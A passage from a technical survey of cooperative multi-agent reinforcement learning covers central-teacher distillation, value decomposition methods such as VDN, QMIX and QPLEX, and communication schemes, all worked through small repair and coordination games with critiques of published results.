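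The methods also give every agent its own network, because under parameter sharing an update for one agent would change all the others. With separate networks, agents lose the benefit of shared experience, and updating them in turn takes longer in large teams. Li and colleagues considered sequential updates for their own method but saw no performance gain, and chose to update all agents together with shared parameters.

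### Copying a central policy

A critic passes on joint information only as a number. A more direct approach, called distillation, is to train a central policy with access to all the information, and then train each agent to imitate its own part of that policy. The central policy is the teacher and the local policies are the students. Any deterministic teacher can be split into local policies without loss when all agents see the state, but most teachers cannot when some agents don't see it.

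The repair problem with the coin toss shows how badly imitation can fail. A central teacher always orders the cheap repair, at a cost of 4. Agent 1 sees the toss, so it can copy its part exactly. Agent 2 can't see the toss, and the teacher has it repair half the time, so its closest imitation is to repair at random with probability one half. When agent 1 has the cheap repair, the average cost is 7, because agent 2 makes a needless repair half the time. When agent 2 has it, the average cost is 17, because the plant stays idle half the time.

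| Policy | Expected cost | Price of decentralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Central teacher | 4 | 0% |
| Best local policies | 5 | 25% |
| Local policies that imitate the teacher | 12 | 200% |

Most of the loss is avoidable, since better local policies exist. Imitation does not find them because it minimises the difference from the teacher's behaviour rather than the cost. A student policy that lacks the teacher's information learns the average of the teacher's actions across situations it cannot tell apart. With continuous actions, this average can be an action the teacher would never take. For example, if the teacher steers a robot left around a pillar half the time and right the other half, the student learns to steer it into the pillar.

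A teacher with access to the true state also never shows its students how to gather information. In the inspection example, the teacher repairs only broken machines and never inspects, at an average cost of 2. A student that imitates it doesn't inspect either and repairs at random, which costs 9.5, whereas inspecting first would cost 3.

Teachers can also be impossible to copy when no information is hidden from the students. In an example from Li and colleagues, three agents must name numbers that add up to 10. The teacher picks 3 or 4 at random for the first agent, always gives the second 3, and chooses the third number to complete the sum. Students that each imitate one agent's part separately succeed only half the time. The loss comes entirely from the teacher's randomness, because a teacher that always chose 4, 3 and 3 would do just as well and be easy to copy.

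Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, separate this loss from a fault in the teacher. They study teams that learn from a fixed set of recorded joint actions, which may contain several ways of coordinating. Their teacher turns random noise into joint actions. Standard training matches noise to recorded actions arbitrarily, so similar noise can lead to conflicting plans and the teacher produces invalid blends of them. Lee and colleagues instead assign each plan its own region of the noise, sized to match how often the plan occurs in the data. This makes the teacher more consistent, but students that draw their noise separately still cannot reproduce a mixture of plans.

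#### Teachers that stay within reach

One remedy is to adapt the central policy, or teacher, to the local policies that learn from it. *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains both together. The teacher controls the team at first, and the local policies gradually take over more of the data collection, so they also learn from situations that their own mistakes create. When the teacher estimates future rewards, it assumes half the time that the local policies will choose the next action, so it can learn to avoid situations that only a better-informed controller could handle.

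Li and colleagues' method, MAGPO, keeps the teacher close to what the students can do. The teacher chooses the agents' actions one after another, taking the earlier choices into account. The students imitate the teacher after each improvement to it, and in the theoretical version the teacher then restarts from the students' policies. Li and colleagues prove that the students improve from round to round, but the proof assumes that every agent sees the state, so it covers teachers that randomise jointly, as in the number game, but not teachers with information the students lack.

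The practical version limits the ratio between the teacher's and the students' action probabilities. A tight limit worked better in a larger version of the number game, where an unrestricted teacher tends to learn plans that the students cannot copy, but it slowed learning in one warehouse task, where the teacher's plans were easier to imitate. Plain distillation fell well behind MAGPO in the number games, which Li and colleagues designed to show this weakness, and also in the standard warehouse tasks.

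## Value decomposition: splitting the team's value into local values

In value decomposition, each agent learns a local value for each of its actions and takes the action with the highest value. These values replace the separate local policies that centralised critics and central teachers are used to train. A centralised training process combines the local values into an estimate of the whole team's reward and adjusts them until the estimate matches the reward the team receives.

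### The individual-global-max condition

Let $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ be agent $i$'s local value and $Q_{\text{tot}}(h, a)$ the team estimate built from all the local values. The agents' separate choices are consistent with the team estimate if

$$\arg\max_{a} Q_{\text{tot}}(h,a) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big).$$

The individual-global-max condition, which Son and colleagues named in 2019, holds when the actions that maximise each agent's local value together maximise the team's value. It reduces the computation needed for training, because Q-learning has to find the best next joint action at every update and can do so by maximising each agent's local value separately.

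The condition concerns the estimate $Q_{\text{tot}}$. If this estimate is wrong, the agents may carry out a joint action that maximises it but not the team's true value.

Private information limits what any decomposition can achieve. In the repair problem with the coin toss, agent 2's local values cannot depend on the toss, so the information loss remains.

### VDN: a sum of local values

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, proposed the simplest team estimate, a sum:

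$$Q_{\text{tot}}(h,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

A sum always satisfies the condition, since each agent can maximise its own term separately. Training minimises the squared difference between $Q_{\text{tot}}(h,a)$ and the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{tot}}(h', a')$, and passes the error back through the sum to every agent's network. If the sum is −6 and the target is −4, the values of both agents' chosen actions rise. No agent needs its own reward, and a local value need not predict any particular reward.

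The sum helps with credit assignment because it attributes part of the reward to each partner. In the earlier example, where each agent's choice adds 0 or 1 to the reward, an independent learner with 100 partners needed about 400 trials to roughly estimate its own effect. The sum for the same team has 102 unknowns (one effect for each of the 101 agents, plus a constant), so 102 suitably varied joint actions determine it exactly.

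Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN in two-agent maze tasks where each agent saw only a small window around itself. VDN did much better than both independent learners and a central learner. The central learner often produced a lazy agent, which did little while its partner did the task.

### Fitting a sum to the repair problem

In the original repair problem, the agents' effects do not add up. If the training data contain all four joint actions equally often, the sum of local values with the smallest squared error rates each agent's actions by their average results over the partner's two actions, as an independent Q-learner would. Repairing looks better by 11 for agent 1 and by 9 for agent 2, so both agents repair, at a cost of 10 instead of 4.

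VDN and independent learning lead to the same preferences in any one-step game where the agents explore separately, so VDN is just as prone to relative overgeneralisation.

Bhustali and colleagues derive the general formula and compare this parallel system, which runs if either machine works, with a series system, which needs both. If $c_f$ is the cost of failure and $c_i$ the cost of agent $i$'s repair, the additive fit makes repairing better by

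$$\frac{c_f}{2} - c_i$$

in both systems. With the costs used here, that is $15 - 4 = 11$ for agent 1 and $15 - 6 = 9$ for agent 2.

| Joint action | Parallel: true cost | Parallel: additive fit | Series: true cost | Series: additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only agent 1 repairs | 4 | 11.5 | 34 | 26.5 |
| Only agent 2 repairs | 6 | 13.5 | 36 | 28.5 |
| Both repair | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Neither repairs | 30 | 22.5 | 30 | 37.5 |

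The preferences are equal because a repair prevents the failure for exactly one of the partner's two actions, which is waiting in the parallel system and repairing in the series system. Averaging over the partner's actions removes this distinction, so both fits lead to two repairs. This is right only in the series system, where the plant needs both machines. Even there, the fitted costs are as inaccurate as in the parallel system, with every entry off by 7.5.

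A sum of local values can also lead to the wrong joint action in series systems. Suppose the plant needs four machines, each costing 4 to repair. If all joint actions are equally frequent, a repair prevents the failure only in the one case out of eight where the other three agents also repair. It therefore saves $30/8 = 3.75$ on average, less than its cost of 4. All four agents would wait, at a cost of 30, although repairing everything costs 16.

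### QMIX: a monotonic mixture

A sum is a stricter requirement than the condition needs. It is enough that $Q_{\text{tot}}$ never falls when a local value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

*QMIX* (2018) introduced a method based on this requirement and noted that the requirement is sufficient but not necessary for the condition. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues give the full account in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

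QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, which takes the local values as inputs and outputs $Q_{\text{tot}}$. Its weights are never negative, which keeps the output monotonic in the local values. With enough units, such a network can approximate any monotonic function. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, take the true state as input and generate the mixing network's weights, so the state can affect $Q_{\text{tot}}$ in any way, including non-monotonically. Training uses the same squared error as VDN. After training, the designer discards the mixing network and hypernetworks, and each agent keeps only its local values.

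Monotonicity allows an agent's action to matter more or less depending on what its partner does, but the agent's ranking of its actions must stay the same. In the repair problem the ranking has to change, because agent 1 should repair if agent 2 waits and wait if agent 2 repairs.

When all joint actions are equally frequent, the best monotonic fit ranks repairing above waiting for both agents. It must therefore rate two repairs at least as highly as either single repair, so it comes closest to the true costs of 4, 6 and 10 by giving all three joint actions their average, 6.67. It reproduces the cost of 30 exactly, so its total squared error is 18.7, compared with 225 for the sum. But the fit cannot distinguish the best joint action from the other two, and both agents' local values favour repairing, so the team again incurs a cost of 10.

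### Inaccurate values can still lead to the best action

Bhustali and colleagues conclude from a similar argument that VDN and QMIX cannot represent the optimal joint action in the parallel system. Their proof establishes something weaker, which is that no monotonic function reproduces all four costs. The following local values add up to a team estimate that does favour the best joint action:

| | Agent 2 waits (−4) | Agent 2 repairs (−10) |
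|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waits (−26)** | −30 | −36 |
| **Agent 1 repairs (0)** | −4 | −10 |

Three of the four entries are correct. The fourth gives the cost of a repair by agent 2 alone as 36 instead of 6, but the error is harmless because the agents never choose that joint action.

The series system is not monotonic either. Agent 1 should repair if agent 2 does, but otherwise a repair only adds 4 to the cost of failure. The best monotonic fit gives 10 for two repairs and 33.3 for everything else, which is inaccurate but leads to the right choice. QMIX can represent neither system exactly, but in the series system the errors fall on joint actions that the team should avoid anyway.

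More generally, a sum of local values can represent any deterministic joint policy by giving each agent's intended action a local value of 1 and its other actions 0. At least one set of deterministic local policies reaches the team optimum, so restricting the team's value to sums or monotonic mixtures causes no policy-class loss. Any avoidable loss comes from fitting the values and counts as learning loss.

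### How the training data decide

Agents collect data with their current policies, so in practice some of the four joint actions occur more often than others, and the fit is most accurate for the most frequent ones. Suppose the data come from a team that follows the best plan, except that each agent independently deviates 5% of the time.

| Joint action | True cost | Monotonic fit, equal data | Additive fit, data near the best plan | Monotonic fit, data near the best plan |
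|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only agent 1 repairs | 4 | 6.67 | 4.08 | 4.00 |
| Only agent 2 repairs | 6 | 6.67 | 33.08 | 28.80 |
| Both repair | 10 | 6.67 | 8.58 | 10.00 |
| Neither repairs | 30 | 30.00 | 28.58 | 28.80 |
| **What the agents choose** | | Both repair | Only agent 1 repairs | Only agent 1 repairs |

Both methods now choose correctly. Most of the error is in the case where only agent 2 repairs, which is rare in these data because it requires both agents to deviate at once.

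The additive fit still gives the correct choice if each agent deviates less than 20% of the time. For the monotonic fit, the limit is 1/17, or about 5.9%. Between these limits, the monotonic fit is more flexible and matches the costs more closely, but it gives a worse choice because it reduces its total error by assigning two repairs the same cost as the best plan.

The data can also keep a team on a poor plan. If agent 2 does the repairing and each agent deviates from this plan less than 13% of the time, the additive fit leads to the same plan again, at a cost of 6.

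The fits depend on the kind of exploration as well as the amount. If the data mix the best plan with random joint actions, "only agent 2 repairs" is no rarer than the other mistakes. Both fits then lead to two repairs, however small the share of random actions. MAVEN, a 2019 extension of QMIX, gives the agents a shared random signal at the start of each episode, so they can try out a whole plan together instead of deviating separately. This requires them to be able to communicate at the first step.

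The climb game shows the same effect in trained networks. With an additive fit to equally frequent joint actions, both agents would choose their third action, for a reward of 5. The best VDN run by Bhustali and colleagues instead reached the joint action worth 6. It estimated that reward at 5.99, but estimated −8.95 for the joint action worth 11. One of the few QMIX runs that found the best joint action estimated its value at 11.10, but estimated −9.54 for the pair of second actions, which is worth 7. Monotonic mixing therefore allows the optimal choice in the climb game, but training rarely finds it.

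### Weighted QMIX

*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) sets the weight of each joint action directly instead of leaving it to exploration. The method trains two estimates of the team's value. One is an ordinary monotonic mixture, from which the agents get their local values. The other is an unrestricted network $\hat Q^*$, which can represent any table of rewards and supplies the training targets. To avoid searching all joint actions, the algorithm selects the next joint action with the highest value under the monotonic mixture and evaluates it with $\hat Q^*$.

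Training gives full weight to the monotonic mixture's errors on promising joint actions and multiplies its errors on the others by a small factor $\alpha$. The "central" version treats the joint actions that seem best as promising. The "optimistic" version instead picks those that the mixture currently underestimates, much as hysteretic Q-learning gives more weight to better-than-expected outcomes.

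Two theorems in the paper state that, with a suitable $\alpha$, the weighted fit has the same best joint action as the original table, whatever the table. The repair problem is a counterexample. If only the best joint action has full weight and $\alpha = 0.1$, the closest monotonic fit gives the following costs:

| Only agent 1 repairs | Only agent 2 repairs | Both repair | Neither repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
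| 4.55 | 6 | 4.55 | 30 |

In the fit, two repairs tie with the best plan. A repair by agent 2 still ranks above waiting when agent 1 waits, so agent 2's local values must favour repairing, and the team incurs a cost of 10. This fit has a weighted squared error of about 3.3, compared with 28.8 for the best fit that leads to the right choice. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces both errors but doesn't reverse their order. The optimistic version produces the same tie.

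The paper's illustration of QMIX's failure is also doubtful. Two agents with three actions each receive 8 if both choose the first, −12 if only one does and 0 otherwise. Rashid and colleagues say the best monotonic fit gives the best joint action a value of −12 and is exact elsewhere, for a squared error of 400. But a fit with 8 for the best joint action and −6 for the other eight has a squared error of 288 and leads to the right choice.

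The experiments give better evidence for the method. In a hunting task with eight agents, the team loses 2 points whenever an agent tries to catch prey alone. QMIX and MADDPG never achieved a positive score, while both versions of weighted QMIX solved the task. Weighted QMIX also did better with long exploration in several StarCraft battles. In a battle with 24 agents, it succeeded whether exploration was reduced over 50,000 steps or a million, whereas QMIX failed with the longer schedule. But on one of the hardest maps, weighted QMIX did worse than ordinary QMIX, which won some battles. A different architecture for $\hat Q^*$ removed much of that deficit.

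### QTRAN and QPLEX

QTRAN, which Son and colleagues introduced in 2019, also learns an unrestricted team value, but pairs it with a sum of local values. The sum has to equal the unrestricted value at the best joint action and must not be lower anywhere else. For the repair problem, the following local values meet these requirements:

| | Agent 2 waits (−4) | Agent 2 repairs (−5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waits (−1)** | −5 | −6 |
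| **Agent 1 repairs (0)** | −4 | −5 |

The sum overestimates the value of the idle plant, giving −5 instead of −30, but it leads to the best joint action. QTRAN can therefore handle many tables that a monotonic function cannot represent. In principle, a designer could find the local values by linear programming, with one requirement for each joint action. That takes too much computation for large teams, so QTRAN turns the requirements into penalties and learns by gradient descent. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues report that this optimisation is difficult in practice and that QTRAN did poorly in StarCraft. In the hunting task it succeeded, but more slowly than weighted QMIX.

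QPLEX, published by Wang and colleagues in 2020, decomposes advantages instead of values. The team's advantage is the amount by which a joint action falls short of the best one:

$$A_{\text{tot}}(h,a) = Q_{\text{tot}}(h,a) - \max_{a'} Q_{\text{tot}}(h,a').$$

The joint advantage is zero for the best joint action and negative for worse ones. Each agent has a local advantage defined the same way. Unlike QMIX's mixing network, the function that combines the local advantages can depend on the joint action.

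This lets QPLEX represent the repair problem exactly. Suppose agent 1's local advantage is 0 for repairing and −1 for waiting, and agent 2's is 0 for waiting and −1 for repairing. The mixing function can multiply agent 2's −1 by 6 when both repair and agent 1's −1 by 26 when both wait. If only agent 2 repairs, it can multiply each −1 by 1, for a total of −2. Adding these advantages to the best reward of −4 gives −10, −30 and −6, which are the correct rewards for these three cases.

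QPLEX can represent every function that satisfies the individual-global-max condition, but it may still fail to learn the right one. In the hunting task, it did no better than QMIX. Rashid and colleagues attribute this to difficulty learning certain value functions.

### Two optimal joint actions

Even QPLEX cannot represent the payoff table of the XOR game, in which two agents must choose different actions. Fu and colleagues prove that no method satisfying the condition can. If agent 1's local values favour one action, only one of the two successful joint actions can have the highest team value. If neither agent's local values favour an action, all four joint actions must have the same team value. Whenever several joint actions are best, the condition requires every combination of the agents' best local actions to be best too.

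A team needs only one of the two successful joint actions in this game, so local values that favour action 1 for one agent and action 2 for the other are enough. Fu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that value decomposition fundamentally fails here. Rashid and colleagues show that, with equally frequent joint actions, a best monotonic fit gives one successful joint action its correct value of 1 and the other three a value of 1/3, so the agents succeed every time. The additive fit gives all four joint actions 0.5, so agents that break ties separately at random succeed only half the time.

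Fu and colleagues' experiments confirm that the training data affect what these methods learn. When they trained VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on all joint actions equally often, none reproduced the payoff table. When the agents collected their own data, mostly by taking the actions they currently preferred, all three methods learned a value of about 1 for one of the successful joint actions, but their values for other joint actions were still wrong.

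QMIX and QPLEX failed on the narrow bridge, where one agent must make way for the other. They scored −1.18 and −1.48 respectively, compared with a best possible −0.48. Fu and colleagues attribute this to limits on what the methods can represent, but identical policies could also explain it. The paper describes the local value networks as shared, and mentions agent IDs only for the policy gradient methods. If two agents with the same value network and mirror-image views of the bridge always take their highest-valued action, they make the same move and neither lets the other pass.

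### When inaccurate values do matter

In a one-step problem, the agents choose correctly as long as the best joint action has the highest estimated value. In longer problems, the size of the estimate also matters because the agents use it to choose between earlier actions.

Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a game of two steps. At the first step, agent 1 alone chooses between a safe branch, where the team receives 7 whatever it does next, and a risky branch with the following rewards:

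| Risky branch | Agent 2: first action | Agent 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: first action** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: second action** | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is to take the risky branch and then both choose the second action. With equally frequent joint actions, the best additive fit is:

| Additive fit | Agent 2: first action | Agent 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: first action** | −1.5 | 2.5 |
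| **Agent 1: second action** | 2.5 | 6.5 |

Agents trained with VDN would choose the right actions in the risky branch, but VDN estimates that branch's value at 6.5 instead of 8. Agent 1 therefore takes the safe branch, which is worth 7, and the team never uses what it has learned about the better one.

The risky rewards are monotonic, because each agent's second action is better whatever its partner does, although Lee and colleagues describe them as non-monotonic. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues use the same table as an example of rewards that QMIX can represent and VDN cannot. This is why the monotonic mixture found the best plan in Lee and colleagues' experiment. A game like the parallel repair problem would have been a harder test for it.

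Better data would also correct VDN's choice. If each agent in the risky branch independently took its second action more than 59% of the time, the additive estimate for the best joint action would exceed 7. Agents that collect their own data may pass that threshold as they improve. In offline learning, agents learn from a fixed set of recorded data, so the proportions cannot change.

### Value decomposition in 2025 and 2026

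QMIX became a standard method. On the StarCraft benchmark that its developers released in 2019, it learned faster and won more often than VDN, COMA and independent Q-learning. Policy gradient methods later caught up. In 2022, Fu and colleagues' versions of PPO matched or beat RODE, a newer value-decomposition method, on nine of ten StarCraft maps, and did better than another such method in five of six football scenarios.

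VDN and QMIX are still common baselines. Bhustali and colleagues included both in their 2026 maintenance benchmark, where they came close to the central optimum in series systems but did worse as redundancy increased. The two-agent analysis offers only a partial explanation, because other decentralised methods also did worse with more redundancy.

Researchers in offline learning have recently returned to monotonic mixing. Earlier work mostly used sums or fully centralised critics because mixing networks were unstable. Lee and colleagues found that the value estimates from mixing networks could grow exponentially, even when the data came from expert teams. The mixing network couples the agents' errors, so an error in one update can become larger in the next. The growing values also distort the training of the policies, which are separate networks in this setting.

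Their remedy rescales the team's values in each batch of data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the average distance from it. They apply the same shift and scale to the training targets, so the solution to the learning problem stays the same. Lee and colleagues then compared sums, mixing networks, centralised critics and independent critics in 16,384 training runs on four continuous control tasks. Mixing networks came first or second in 17 of 24 combinations of task and training method. In StarCraft, all four approaches performed similarly on the original benchmark, but mixing networks did better on a more random version. They caution that rewards in most of these tasks depend only weakly on how the agents' actions combine.

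## Letting agents share something when they act

Centralised critics and value decomposition use joint information only in training, so neither can remove the loss that comes from what agents don't know when they act. A communication link can remove it, but what the agents should send depends on which loss the team suffers.

In the two-lights problem, two agents must choose different actions if both of their private lights are on, and the same action otherwise. The best local policies fail a quarter of the time. If agent 1 can first send one bit telling agent 2 whether light 1 is on, the team never fails. Agent 1 always chooses action 0, and agent 2 chooses action 1 only if both lights are on. The bit therefore lowers the cost from 0.25 to 0. Random numbers or role labels would leave the cost at 0.25, because they contain no information about the lights.

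In the XOR game with identical policies, by contrast, the agents have nothing to observe, so exchanging observations doesn't help. But they can use labels or compare random numbers to decide which agent takes which action.

Choosing in turn can help with both problems because the order works like a label and an earlier choice can work like a message. With two lights, agent 1 can choose action 1 if its light is on and action 0 if it is off. Agent 2 sees this choice, infers whether agent 1's light is on, and picks the same or the opposite action as required.

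| What the agents share | Two lights, separate policies: cost | XOR game, identical policies: best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 50% |
| Observations | 0 | 50% |
| Role labels | 0.25 | 100% |
| Separately drawn random numbers | 0.25 | Close to 100% if the numbers are long |
| Earlier choices, in a fixed order | 0 | 100% |

### Messages with a price

In a plain Dec-POMDP, a message is an action that the partner observes one step later, which is too late in a one-step problem. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added a separate message phase to each step, so agents observe, send messages, read everyone's messages and then act. Messages arrive instantly and without errors, but the designer can make sending them reduce the team's reward.

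If messages carry no penalty, Pynadath and Tambe prove that no policy beats having agents share all their observations, since teammates can ignore what they don't need. The problem then becomes a multi-agent POMDP, and its complexity drops from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. If messages do carry a penalty, the problem is NEXP-complete again. The general model includes penalties so high that agents never send messages, so it is at least as hard as planning for a team that cannot communicate.

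When messages have a cost, silence can convey information. In the repair problem where only agent 1 sees whose repair is cheap, let each message cost $c$. Suppose agent 1 sends a message only when agent 2 has the cheap repair, and otherwise repairs its own machine. The expected cost is then $4 + c/2$, which is lower than the 5 expected without messages if $c$ is below 2. If agent 1 reported every toss, messages would lower the expected cost only if $c$ were below 1.

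Roth (2007), in *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams*, avoids planning all messages in advance. The designer computes a policy for a central controller, and the agents decide during operation when to talk:

1. Every agent works out which joint action is best on average, given only what the whole team knows.
2. Each agent then works out which joint action the team would choose if it also knew that agent's unsent observations.
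3. If the change would save more than the price of a message, the agent broadcasts those observations.
4. The others update and check again, because the news may make their own observations worth sending.
5. When nobody has anything more to send, the agents carry out the joint action.

In the repair problem, this rule finds the best policy. If the team's default is for agent 1 to repair, agent 1 stays silent when its repair costs 4 and sends a message when it costs 6, because the message then saves 2.

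With the two lights, however, the rule fails even if sending messages adds no cost. An agent whose light is on expects the team to fail half the time, whether it plans matching or different actions. Its observation alone doesn't change this expectation, so it sends nothing, and the cost stays at 0.25. The rule fails because it values each agent's observations separately, and here they are useful only in combination.

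Roth tested the rule on a noisier version of the two-agent tiger problem. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left once sends nothing, because the team would keep listening anyway. After it has heard the tiger there twice, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 34.2, compared with 32.8 for listening, so it sends both observations in one message. The table gives averages over 20,000 runs of six steps.

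| When agents send | Reward | Messages | Observations sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 7.14 | 10 | 10 |
| When the expected gain exceeds the price | 5.31 | 1.77 | 5.13 |
| At random | −2.18 | 2.31 | 5.12 |

The rule kept about three quarters of the reward with less than a fifth of the messages. Agents that sent messages at random times shared just as many observations but did far worse, so the rule's advantage came from its timing.

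### Choosing in turn

The Multi-Agent Transformer, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines the observations of all agents and then produces their actions one at a time:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

When agents choose in sequence, their joint policy is a product of one factor per agent, and each factor depends on the joint history $h$ and the choices already made. Any probability distribution over joint actions factors in this way, so the agents can match any policy a central controller could use. However, the last of $n$ agents has to wait for $n-1$ earlier choices. The agents also need a fixed order, which they can't agree on if nothing distinguishes them.

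In a weaker version, agents see earlier choices but not each other's observations. The order in which they act then matters. In the repair problem with the coin toss, signalling lowers the cost to 4 if agent 1 goes first. If agent 2 goes first, it has to choose without knowing the toss, and the cost stays at 5. A choice between two actions carries at most one bit, so an agent can't use it to report much.

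### Action-Graph Policies

Gupta and colleagues wanted agents to coordinate without waiting for each other. Their Action-Graph Policies work as follows at each step:

1. For each action open to it, an agent computes a vector from its observation and that action.
2. An attention network, which forms weighted averages with learned weights, mixes the vectors of all agents.
3. Each agent averages the mixed vectors of its own actions into a "coordination context".
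4. All agents act at once, each using its own observations and its context.

Agents don't see each other's chosen actions, but the mixing step needs a vector from every agent that encodes its observations. One round of broadcasts is enough if every agent then runs the whole network. If each agent computes only its own part, the two attention layers in the experiments need two rounds. Computation grows with the square of the number of agent-action pairs, so ten agents with ten actions each need 10,000 weights per layer for each set of averages.

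These policies achieved the 95.7% success rate in the game where only the two agents with the highest of six private numbers must act. In a harder version, the team also loses 0.5 if two agents with nearly equal numbers both act. The new policies still succeeded about 96% of the time, while existing methods did worse than in the original game. Gupta and colleagues summarise the results of their coordination games as 80–95% success for the new policies and 10–25% for existing methods.

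Gupta and colleagues attribute the gain to modelling how the agents' actions depend on each other. But an agent that receives all six numbers can act if its own is among the two highest, and six agents that do this independently always succeed, with or without the penalty. Removing the links between agents reduced success to the level of the existing methods, but it also stopped the agents from receiving each other's observations. None of the ablations gives independent agents all six numbers, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from modelling the dependence between actions or from sharing observations.

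The same problem affects the six tasks with moving agents, where Action-Graph Policies earned the highest final return every time. In one of them, a speaker knows the target but cannot move, and a listener can move but does not know the target. The task is supposed to test whether the agents learn to communicate, but the method passes the speaker's observation to the listener in coded form before either acts.

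Sharing observations also doesn't distinguish agents that observe the same thing. All agents use the same encoder and attention weights, so in the XOR game without agent numbers, both agents would compute the same context and prefer the same action. In the six-agent game, the agents' private numbers break this symmetry.

### Diamond Attention

Patil and colleagues designed Diamond Attention for teams without such differences. At every step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it with its observation. It then ignores every teammate with a lower number, so the agent with the highest number sees no teammates and the one with the lowest sees all of them. All agents run the same network on the remaining observations and on task features such as landmarks or enemies, then act simultaneously. Because their inputs differ, one network can give them different roles after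 a single round of communication.

The next table shows success rates in the XOR game, where all agents must choose different actions. The first number in each cell is for agents that take their most probable action, and the second is for agents that sample from their learned probabilities.

| Method | 2 agents, 2 actions | 3 agents, 3 actions | Trained with 2 agents, tested with 3; 3 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
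| Six existing methods with shared policies | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |
| Multi-Agent Transformer | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0.44 |
| Diamond Attention | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Diamond Attention without the ranking | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |

The game has nothing to observe, so sharing observations cannot explain the rise from 0.5 to 1. The random ranking can.

After training with two agents, Diamond Attention never succeeded with three, although agents choosing at random would succeed 22% of the time. This is probably because two agents produce only two ranks, so the network never learned what a third agent should do. Training also broke down for larger teams. Patil and colleagues put the limit at five agents in one place and above five in another. Five agents acting at random succeed in only 3.8% of attempts, so a learner has few successes to learn from.

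After training in small StarCraft battles, Diamond Attention won 49.7% of larger ones without retraining, while versions with no ranking, or with unstructured noise in its place, won none. All three versions received every agent's observations, so this comparison isolates the effect of the ranking. The ranking reduced wins in the training battles, where Diamond Attention won 83.2% and the other two versions won all of them. These results come from only one pair of scenarios.

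### Is execution still decentralised?

| Method | What each agent sends | Rounds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Roth's rule | Unsent observations, if they are worth the price | From none to one per agent |
| Multi-Agent Transformer | Its observation, then its action | One, then one per agent in turn |
| Action-Graph Policies | Its observation and available actions, in coded form | One or two |
| Diamond Attention | Its observation and a random number | One |

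A received message is part of an agent's history, so a team that communicates can still fit the definition of a Dec-POMDP. The definition then has to include the communication link, with its delays, errors and penalties for sending messages. Roth includes such a penalty. The other three designs give every agent all current observations at every step without one. If the agents also remember what they receive, each can run its own copy of a central controller. The computation is then spread over several machines, but the designs assume that no information is lost.

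Comparisons with methods such as QMIX or independent PPO, whose agents act on local observations, are hard to interpret because the new designs change both the architecture and the information agents act on. Only a baseline with the same observations could show how much the architecture adds.

Relying on the link also adds a new way for the system to fail. Patil and colleagues write that their system tolerates delays and failed agents because it does not need synchronised global communication, yet its ranking needs a number from every agent at every step. Suppose two repair agents each broadcast a number, and the one with the higher number repairs. If both broadcasts fail, neither agent sees a higher number than its own, so both repair, at a cost of 10.

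### Language-model teams

When the agents are language models, an observation is a prompt and an action is a written reply, so messages are ordinary actions. The agents still need to agree on what a message means. In the two-lights problem, if agent 2 reads agent 1's bit the wrong way round, the team fails whenever light 2 is on, which is half the time and twice as often as with no message.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found this kind of failure in models that had not trained together. In their game, one player sees a cat or a dog and can either signal with a light, which doesn't affect the score, or show the animal to the other player, which takes 5 off the team's score. A correct guess by the other player adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 10. Showing the animal therefore guarantees 5, but mixed pairs of models scored well below that.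 Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. GPT-5.2 showed the animal about 75% of the time, but only 5% when told that its partner was another copy of itself. Adding the same written coordination principles to every model's prompt led the pairs to choose the safe 5 consistently.

Agents trained on a joint reward can develop a common code. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, treat a team of language models as a Dec-POMDP in which each model replies from its own conversation history. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, so no agent can compare a value for each one. Policy gradients avoid this because they need only the probability of the reply that the agent wrote. MAGRPO (2025) trains the models on joint rewards without a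 critic, and later work added a centralised critic.

Chen and colleagues also give each agent a small network that summarises what it has seen and received. During training, this network learns to predict the partner's next action and hidden facts about the task, using correct answers from the simulator. After training, each agent uses only its own summary, so execution stays local. In Minecraft, web search and tool use, the method did better than the same kind of training without these summaries, especially in tasks with many turns.

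In other systems trained on a shared reward, the agents have less private information to begin with. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), one model acts at a time and the team receives a single reward at the end. If every model reads the whole dialogue, the team is closer to a central controller that acts in turns.

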